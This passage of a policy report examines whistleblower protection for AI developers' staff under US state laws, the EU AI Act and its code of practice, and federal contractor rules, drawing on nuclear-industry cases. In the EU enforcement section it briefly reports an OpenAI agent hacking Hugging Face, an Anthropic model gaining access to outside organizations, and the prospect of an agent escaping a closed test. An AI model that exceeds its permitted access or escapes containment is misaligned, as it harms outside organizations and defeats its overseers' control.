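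Connecticut took nearly the opposite approach from New York. Its frontier-model rules deal only with whistleblowers and impose no public disclosure duties (Davis Polk, *Connecticut’s AI legislation*). The ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026, and large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*), which is about one minute of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

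Connecticut may have filled one gap in California's law. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a duty to investigate employees' reports and act immediately to eliminate dangers. That duty would address the failure at Davis-Besse more directly than a monthly update, although $1,000 is a weak incentive to comply.

| State | AI-specific ban on retaliation | Attorney general's maximum for safety and disclosure breaches | Penalty for retaliation |
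|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Yes | $1 million | $10,000, from the Labor Commissioner |
| **New York** | No; general labor law applies | $1 million, then $3 million | None under the RAISE Act |
| **Illinois** | Yes, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $10,000 to the employee, under the general act |
| **Connecticut** | Yes | No such duties | $1,000, sought by the attorney general |

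None of these states lets its attorney general seek a penalty for retaliation that would matter to a large developer. The simplest fix would be to add retaliation to the breaches that carry the $1 million penalty, which would not require a new agency or a licensing system.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could weaken these laws before they have much effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then turned to the courts. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, updated in August 2026, warns that some state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

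An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. After Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York frontier laws. The firm thought the Illinois law might be more exposed to a challenge because it requires audits. The Senate draft discussed in September would have overridden state AI laws, while the three newest federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

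Companies have their own reasons to accept state rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national approach. But a common standard based on current state laws would also spread their weak penalties for retaliation.

SB 53 does not apply where a federal statute overrides it. If Congress overrode only its safety and disclosure rules, the Labor Code protections might survive, since the law allows valid parts to remain in force when others fail. Section 1102.5 would probably survive too, because it applies to every industry. But it protects reports of violations, and an AI company would then have fewer state duties to violate. Unless Congress replaced those duties, employees could keep their general right to report lawbreaking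 but lose protection for many of the safety warnings that SB 53 now covers.

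## What do the EU AI Act and its code of practice require?

The European Union can impose much larger penalties on an AI developer than any American state can. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission has these powers to control the risks of models, and protection against retaliation comes from a separate EU law that national authorities and courts enforce.

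The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It binds any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Article 55 does not cover how the provider treats its staff.

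### The Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU Whistleblower Directive, to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The Commission warned in November 2025 that this protection would begin only on August 2, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before then, a worker had to show that the report also concerned another EU law that the Directive covered, such as one on product safety or data protection.

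A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so an engineer in Dublin relies on Irish law and one in Paris on French law, but the minimum requirements are the same. A private employer with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days, have someone impartial follow it up, and tell the worker within three months what it has done or plans to do. California requires monthly updates, but only from large frontier developers. The 50-worker threshold generally applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's small European subsidiary might not need a channel.

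Workers may report to a public authority without telling their employer first. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

The Directive protects many more people than California's SB 53. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, trainees, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues who help someone report. A freelance model tester who lost the next assignment after reporting a breach would have a claim. The Directive also defines retaliation broadly, to include suspension, threats, harassment and a poor performance review. A worker put on paid leave, as in the TVA case, would have a much stronger claim under the Directive.

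The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a law the Directive covers. The information can be about a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely, or about conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. A worker who warns of a danger that breaches no rule is not protected. This limit matters less under the AI Act than in California, because Article 55 obliges the company to deal with systemic risks. An engineer who sees managers ignore evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can reasonably report a suspected breach, whatever their job title.

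The burden of proof also favors the worker. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on justified grounds. In nuclear and Californian cases, the worker's side must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

Penalties are the weakest part. Each member state sets its own penalties for retaliating, obstructing a report or revealing who made it. The Directive requires these penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive but sets no minimum amount, and the AI Act's 3% ceiling does not apply to them.

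### Can staff in California rely on it?

Most frontier developers are American, and many of the people who know most about their models work in California. The Directive does not specify whether it covers people who work outside the EU. Suppose a developer skips a safety evaluation of a model it sells in Europe, then dismisses two of its engineers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, after they report this to the Commission. The Directive might not cover the engineer in San Francisco.

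The Dublin engineer can sue under Irish law. The San Francisco engineer would first have to persuade a European court that it could hear a dispute about a job in California and that European law governed it. An engineer hired and employed in California by the American parent company seems unlikely to succeed on either point. An employee temporarily in California on an Irish contract would have a better chance.

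California law may not help either. The Commission is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists, and the state's general whistleblower law protects reports of breaches of American law. An engineer in San Francisco who told only the Commission about a breach of the AI Act could therefore be unprotected under both EU and California law. If the same facts also suggest a breach of SB 53, as a skipped evaluation often would, it would be safer to report them to the California attorney general as well.

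### What the code says about risk culture

The code of practice is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. Its passage on speaking up is in the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Measure 8.3, signatories will "promote a healthy risk culture" and take steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure then gives examples of indicators of such a culture:

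- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- the people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately;
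- the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

This is close to the NRC's idea of a safety-conscious work environment, and in some ways more practical. An anonymous survey could detect the silence among the test engineer's colleagues, which no ban on retaliation would address. A company that left reports unanswered, as Davis-Besse's managers did, would fail the fifth indicator even if it punished nobody.

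The last indicator covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, including contractors, and has no geographical limit. It lists legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as forms of retaliation. It also covers information about a systemic risk even when the company has broken no law. But it is worded for people who take information outside the company, and does not clearly protect someone who only tells a manager.

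The bigger limitation is that these are only examples, joined by "and/or". A signatory could decline to survey its staff and argue that it promotes a healthy culture by other means. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, has a firmer test. A company is presumed to comply if it meets all the listed conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Measure 8.3 has no comparable test, so a company cannot be sure it has done enough, and the Commission would struggle to prove that it has not.

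The chapter is flexible partly because it applies to companies of very different sizes, and the NRC's guidance left employers similar discretion. But the NRC can follow up on a vague expectation by inspecting a particular plant and issuing an order. The code's vagueness is harder to remedy because the Commission's powers to order changes concern the model.

### Who has signed, and what that changes

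The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. The others are IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to this report. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

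An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight have since disappeared and one has been added, but every large American company that was on it remains.

Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the commitments a company has made under the code.

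The code is not legally binding, even on companies that sign it. The chapter itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The EU's 2026 simplification law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of conformity. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory solely for breaking Measure 8.3. It has to show that the company also failed to meet a duty in the Act.

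Signatories to the code agree to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management, so that they can show the Commission on request that they follow the chapter. They must also review every year whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework included a promise not to retaliate, the review would have to cover that promise.

### The Commission's powers over models

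The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The simplification law did not change its main powers over these models, which are set out in Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

The Commission normally begins an investigation under Article 91, which lets it ask for the documents a provider must keep under the Act, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

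Under Article 93, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined under Article 101.

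That article also allows fines for breaking the Act, for refusing information or access, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of sales. This maximum is 1,500 times California's maximum for a safety violation.

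The European Commission's power to take a model off the market resembles the NRC's control over a reactor's restart, but a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Under the code, the company must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, though it can sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. If the Commission removed the model from the EU market, the company could still sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

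### Are binding commitments like a confirmatory order?

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under Article 93(3) (ai-act-law.eu), if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare no further grounds for action. This is much like the bargain in a nuclear confirmatory order.

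But the commitments must be measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. At Point Beach, the NRC obtained training for managers, focus groups and a new survey of employees. A developer could offer the Commission similar measures on the theory that frightened staff make dangerous models more likely, which the code's section on risk culture supports. The Commission would find it harder to insist on them, because its case would concern the model and the developer could offer a technical fix instead.

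The consequences of breaking a commitment are also less clear. Breaking the Point Beach order would have been a violation in itself, but Article 101 does not mention broken commitments. The Commission could argue that ignoring a binding decision infringes the Act, or it could formally request the same measure and then fine the company for refusing. The company could contest either approach.

The simplification law created a stronger version for a different set of cases. It put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. Under the new Articles 75a to 75d, the AI Office can:

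- enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and ask staff for explanations;
- make the company's commitments binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them;
- fine the company for breaking a commitment;
- impose a daily penalty, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, until it complies.

For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the daily maximum would be about $6.8 million. This is closer to a confirmatory order than Article 93 is. Inspectors who can question staff could also learn a lot about a workplace. But the commitments must concern the Act's rules for AI systems, which cover matters such as banned uses and telling people they are talking to a machine. The same law postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. None of these rules requires a company to let its staff speak up, and the inspectors cannot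 enter an office in San Francisco.

### Would a poor speak-up culture be enough?

Suppose an anonymous survey leaks from a developer that has signed the code. In it, half the safety staff say they are afraid to raise concerns, but there is no sign that any model is unsafe. The Commission's powers would probably apply as follows.

| Power | Could the Commission use it because of the survey alone? |
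|---|---|
| **Information request** (Article 91) | Probably, to check whether the company manages systemic risk as it says it does |
| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | Only if the company's answers left its compliance with the Act in doubt, and the evaluation would examine the model |
| **Requested measures** (Article 93) | Very unlikely without evidence of a serious systemic risk |
| **Binding commitments** (Article 93) | Only if the company offered them as a way to reduce a systemic risk |
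| **Fine** (Article 101) | No, unless the company also broke the Act or gave a false or incomplete answer |

The third row has an odd gap. The Commission's general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, on which the code's culture measure is based. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, but it would normally need an evaluation that had raised serious concern about the model before it could request a change in how the company manages risk.

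The information request is therefore the most useful of these powers for a speak-up requirement. The AI Office could ask a signatory for its survey results, the number of concerns its staff raised, and the outcome of each. A company whose reply concealed a case of retaliation could be fined up to 3% of turnover for misleading the Office, even though the retaliation itself would bring only a national penalty. As with the NRC's demand to the University of Missouri, the company would have to describe its problems honestly but would not have to fix them.

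A bad culture matters much more once something has gone wrong with a model. If managers had ignored staff who warned that a test was inadequate, those warnings would help prove that the company negligently failed to assess a risk. The fine would punish the company for mishandling the risk and give other companies a reason to listen to their staff, but it would come after the warning had failed to prevent the problem.

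### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, and the page does not limit use to people in the EU. They can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Anonymity is an advantage for staff in California, who may have no legal protection if their employer finds out they made a report.

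The AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and tells the sender within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A separate tool takes complaints from the public, but these cannot be anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

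The channel is for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office cannot reinstate a dismissed worker or award back pay, so the worker has to seek those remedies from a national court or authority. The NRC cannot compensate workers either, but it can punish retaliation, which the AI Office has no express power to do.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety as well as copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU,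 noted a change from the office's earlier, very cooperative approach.

The summer's incidents tested the new powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests to the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention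 how the companies treat employees who raise concerns.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One obstacle may be Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (text reproduced by ETO, a Georgetown University research project). The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but if an agent escaped from a closed test, the company could argue that it never meant to test in the real world. The code supports the opposite view, because its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risks during development too. It also asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

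The answer will also affect whistleblowers, because if the Act does not cover internal tests, an employee who reports a dangerous one may not be reporting a breach of the Act. The Directive would still protect an employee in Europe who had reasonable grounds to think that the Act applied, and the experts' disagreement makes those grounds easier to show.

The Commission appears not to have fined a model provider or made any commitments binding so far. It may also lack the staff to look closely at workplaces. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. That is about one person for each provider that received a request. The simplification law calls for the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

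The AI Office has few staff and no inspectors based at the companies, so it needs insiders to tell it where to look. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The whistleblower channel had been open for about eight months by then.

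## Can government buyers require it by contract?

A government that cannot license a company may still be able to set conditions as its customer. The US Department of Energy has done this for decades at its nuclear weapons and cleanup sites. Private contractors run most of these sites outside the NRC's licensing system, and the department owns the sites, regulates their safety and is the contractors' customer.

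The Department of Energy writes safety duties into its contracts and can cut a contractor's fee for poor safety performance. Since 1988, the Atomic Energy Act has let it fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. Its rule 10 CFR Part 708 bans retaliation against contractors' employees who raise concerns and lets them bring complaints to the department. Its guidance also adopts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's idea of a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise safety concerns. An agency buying an AI model has much less power over the seller than the department has over its contractors.

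### The Hanford Waste Treatment Plant

The Hanford site in Washington State holds about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, left over from making plutonium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel National to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS, managed research and technology for the project.

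Tamosaitis was worried about the vessels that would mix the waste. If solids settled at the bottom, flammable hydrogen could build up, or enough plutonium could collect to risk a nuclear chain reaction. Bechtel had until June 30, 2010, to resolve the mixing problem, and a fee of several million dollars depended on meeting that deadline. As the deadline passed, Tamosaitis presented a list of about 50 unresolved issues. On July 2, URS removed him from the project and had him escorted off the site. It later gave him a basement office and little to do.

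URS denied retaliating and argued that Bechtel had wanted Tamosaitis removed because of an email he had sent. Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that advises the Energy Department on its nuclear sites. The board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine contractors or give them orders.

The board's investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In Recommendation 2011-1, issued in June 2011, the board concluded that the project's safety culture was flawed and that managers discouraged technical dissent, especially dissent that threatened the schedule or budget. It thought Tamosaitis's removal had shown other employees what could happen to people who questioned decisions.

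The board blamed the department's managers as well as the contractors. It recommended that the energy secretary take direct charge of improving the culture and find out whether other sites had the same problem. The department had set the deadline and the fee and, like the contractors, wanted the plant finished. An agency that is waiting for a product may not welcome an engineer who says it isn't ready, even if the contract requires the supplier to listen to such people.

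Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation, although the department disputed some of the findings. Its plan included training managers, assessing the culture at other sites, and giving more weight to safety culture in the contractor's performance reviews. The department's safety office reviewed the project again in January 2012 and still found employees who were unwilling to challenge management openly or unsure whether they could. Later that year the department halted much of the work on the parts of the plant most affected by technical problems, including those with mixing.

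Tamosaitis never got his job back. URS laid him off in October 2013, and the following February it fired Donna Busche, the project's nuclear safety manager, who had also accused the companies of retaliation. URS denied that either dismissal was retaliation. A federal appeals court ruled that Tamosaitis was entitled to a jury trial. He settled with URS's new owner for $4.1 million in 2015, and Bechtel remained in charge of building the plant.

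The largest payment came after Tamosaitis, Busche and a former federal manager, Gary Brunson, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. In November 2016 Bechtel and URS's owner agreed to pay $125 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that they had charged the department for substandard work and used contract money for lobbying.

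That is more than 500 times the NRC's fine at Wolf Creek. The settlement was about overcharging rather than retaliation, but it depended on information from employees who said the companies had punished them. Government buyers have an advantage over an ordinary regulator because an AI developer that knowingly lies about its safety testing to win or keep a federal contract may face far more than a small fine if an employee can prove it.

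### How rarely the department penalized contractors

In *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems beyond Hanford. The Energy Department had issued only two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation in the previous 20 years.

In 2013, the department had also decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its ban on retaliation over nuclear safety, even though it had enforced that part before. Its guidance described what counted as evidence of a chilled workplace but did not clearly set out how officials should hold the contractor responsible, so they could find a breach and not be sure how to respond.

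The GAO also criticized the assessments that followed Recommendation 2011-1. The department had let sites use flawed and inconsistent methods, so it could not reliably judge how willing employees were to speak up. A contract that lets a supplier survey its own staff without specifying the method could have the same problem. The NRC's practice of asking companies to justify whom they survey is a better model.

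While the GAO was preparing its report, the contractor that runs the department's Savannah River site in South Carolina dismissed Sandra Black, who headed its employee concerns program and was responsible for protecting other employees. Black said the company was punishing her for speaking to the GAO, but the company denied it.

In December 2016 the department issued a rule clarifying that it could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. The rule resolved the legal doubt but did not address the department's reluctance to penalize companies it relied on.

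The Energy Department owned the sites where its contractors worked, paid nearly all their costs there, and had staff on the premises. If it seldom punished retaliation under those conditions, an agency that buys access to a chatbot is unlikely to do better unless its contract specifies exactly what the company must do and what happens if it doesn't.

### The protection contractors' employees already have

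Federal law already forbids most government contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers, whatever their industry. The main statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of companies with federal contracts or grants, employees of their subcontractors, and people hired under personal services contracts. Another statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers suppliers to the Defense Department and NASA. Its basic ban uses nearly the same words as the main statute's (govinfo, *Contractor employees*).

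CustomsMobile's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* reproduces the main statute's list of what an employee may report:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- serious waste of federal money;
- misuse of authority in connection with a contract or grant;
- a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety;
- breaches of laws, rules or regulations that relate to a contract or grant.

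The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these, and must take it to someone on a second list. That list includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, the federal officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and the courts. It also includes managers and other employees at the company whose job is to investigate or deal with misconduct. It does not include journalists or state officials acting only as regulators.

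An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general, the internal watchdog for fraud and misconduct at the federal agency involved. Unless the complaint is frivolous or another authority has already dealt with it, the inspector general investigates and normally reports within 180 days. The agency head then has 30 days to rule on the complaint.

The agency head can order the company to stop the retaliation, take the employee back, and pay lost wages, other damages and legal costs. If the agency refuses relief, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof is similar to the one in nuclear cases.

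These remedies are for the person who complained. The statutes set no fine for retaliation and do not require the agency to find out whether colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Employees may also doubt that the investigator is independent. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Most of their staff stayed, but an engineer thinking of reporting a company the administration favors might reasonably hesitate. The right to go to court after 210 days matters more when employees have such doubts.

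### Does a dangerous model count?

If a company has broken no rule, California's SB 53 does not protect a product engineer who reports that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company also sells a chatbot to a federal agency, the federal contractor statute might protect the engineer, even if the engineer does not work on that contract.

The statute's wording favors the engineer. Mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law must relate to a federal contract or grant, but the statute doesn't require this of dangers to public health or safety. Courts usually assume that Congress intends such differences. The statute also protects "an employee of a contractor" without requiring that the employee work on the contract.

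On this reading, the statute fills several of the gaps in SB 53. It protects people outside the safety team and the staff of subcontractors, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The employee can also report the danger to a responsible manager before telling the government.

A company could reasonably reply that a statute about contractors, enforced by the agencies that hire them, was never meant to cover every part of a business that sells something to the government. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, gave this argument some support in a House debate on July 20, 2026, when he described the protected reports as including dangers to health and safety "related to a contract or grant" (Congressional Record, 2026). His summary carries much less weight than the statute's text, but a company's lawyers could still quote it.

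The employee also has to complain first to the inspector general of the agency involved, and it may not be obvious which agency that is when the danger has nothing to do with any purchase. An inspector general who thinks the matter lies outside the agency's business may give it little attention. The employee could then go to court, but only after months of delay.

The danger must also be "substantial and specific". Courts applying similar words in the law for federal employees have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. An engineer with test results showing that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen has a much stronger claim than one who believes that AI in general may become uncontrollable. Many of the most worrying AI risks fall between these two cases, because they could be enormous but nobody can say when they might happen.

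Two exceptions could matter a good deal for AI. The first concerns intelligence work. The defense statute excludes the intelligence community and related disclosures, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701*, and the main statute has a similar exclusion. Someone who learned of a dangerous capability while adapting a model for an intelligence agency might therefore have no protection under either statute.

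Whether the defense whistleblower statute protects a developer's employees can depend on what kind of agreement the government signed. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, using an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement that the law treats separately from ordinary procurement contracts. The statute defines a contractor as someone awarded a contract, so a company whose only dealings with the military took this form could argue that the statute does not cover its employees. Most large developers also sell to the government in more ordinary ways, often through resellers, so their employees may be protected anyway. But to find out, an employee would first have to work out the company's sales arrangements.

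### The bill to strengthen contractor protections

Congress is close to expanding both statutes. On May 21, the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (S. 4631) without objection (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate's version, reproduced on Congress.wiki (2026), would make these main changes:

| | Current law | S. 4631 as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
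| **People protected** | Employees of contractors and subcontractors, and personal services contractors | Also the contractors and subcontractors themselves, and former employees who spoke up before they left |
| **Refusing an order** | No express protection | Protects refusal to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract |
| **Reprisal at an official's request** | Banned, unless the official has the authority to order it and leaves the company no choice | Banned; no executive branch official has the authority to request it |
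| **Private arbitration** | A federal appeals court allowed it in 2020 | An agreement signed before the dispute cannot take away the right to go to court |
| **Intelligence work** | Excluded | Exclusion repealed |

The arbitration change could be especially useful to AI company employees whose employment agreements keep disputes out of court. A public trial lets colleagues learn what happened, and the prospect of one gives the company a stronger reason to treat the employee fairly.

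Protecting subcontractors themselves might help the small firms that test models for larger developers. Currently, a developer can drop such a firm without firing anyone. Under the Senate's bill, a testing firm that was a subcontractor on a federal contract could have its own claim if the developer dropped it for reporting a danger. If the model had no connection to a federal contract, the firm testing it would probably still be unprotected.

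The bill also lists a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as a separate item, again without mentioning a contract. This would make it somewhat harder for a company to argue that the danger must relate to a contract.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, in July. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026), both versions end the exclusion for intelligence work. But the text in the Congressional Record does not repeal the exclusion.

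The House took up the Senate's bill on November 30. Representative Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, argued for it by citing a finding from the housing department's inspector general that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. The bill won a voice vote, but Grothman's objection that too few members were present then postponed the decision (Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026)). The House passed the bill with amendments on December 2, so it now returns to the Senate (Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026)).

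If the House substituted its July text, the intelligence exclusion would remain, and the Senate would have to decide whether to accept it. The two chambers need to agree before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or the sponsors will have to start again. The chances seem good because both chambers have passed very similar bills without a recorded fight, but the legislative calendar is crowded in the last weeks of a session.

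If S. 4631 becomes law, it will protect people after they speak up or refuse an order, but it won't require an AI developer to investigate what they report, survey its staff or tell its directors. An agency that wants those things would have to put them in the contract.

### The government's new AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, had a chance to impose speak-up requirements by contract in 2026. After two rounds of public comment, it issued a standard clause for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause took effect on October 19. It is a temporary departure from the GSA's regulations, and a formal rule with another comment period will follow, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

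The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the GSA clause as mainly a set of safeguards for government data. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only for its own internal work.

None of the requirements that Wiley or Will describes deals with employees' safety concerns. The clause does not require an anonymous channel, as California does, or timely feedback, which the NRC expects. It gives the government the right to test the model, but not to interview the people who built it.

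Two of its notice requirements could still help employees indirectly. The company must tell the government within 72 hours if it materially violates the clause. It must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. If managers loosened a guardrail on a model an agency was using and did not report it, an engineer would have something specific to tell the agency's contracting officer.

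The contractor statute would probably protect that report, because the breach relates directly to a federal contract. A company might argue that breaking a contract term does not violate a law or regulation, but the employee could reply that hiding a weakened safeguard from the customer is gross mismanagement of the contract.

The GSA could add a short speak-up term when it writes the formal rule. The term could set deadlines for answering concerns and require independent review of dismissals and outside staff surveys that use a government-approved method. It could also require the supplier to give everyone who works on the model, including contractors, a confidential way to report, and to tell the government about any official finding of retaliation. The term would need to state the consequences of a breach, since vague consequences were one of the Energy Department's problems. For example,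 the agency could withhold a fixed share of its payments until the supplier completed an overdue investigation.

Suppliers would object that buying software doesn't entitle the government to regulate their whole workforce. That objection is fair if the term covers employees who work on unrelated products, but much weaker for those who build and test the model the government is buying, because their silence could leave the government with a dangerous product. The GSA has already shown that it is willing to override a supplier's standard terms. According to Wiley, the GSA's clause takes precedence over any conflicting company policy.

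### Contractors and Congress

By contrast, a White House order from November 20, 2026 lets the government limit what contractors tell Congress. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors and subcontractors must tell the White House and the contracting agency when Congress asks them for information. They must then follow instructions about what to withhold. If they don't, agencies may end their contracts or bar them from future ones.

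The administration argues that officials cannot share confidential information with contractors who may pass it to Congress. That is a real concern for some government work, but the order could also keep Congress from learning about an AI company's safety problem if the administration would rather not discuss it.

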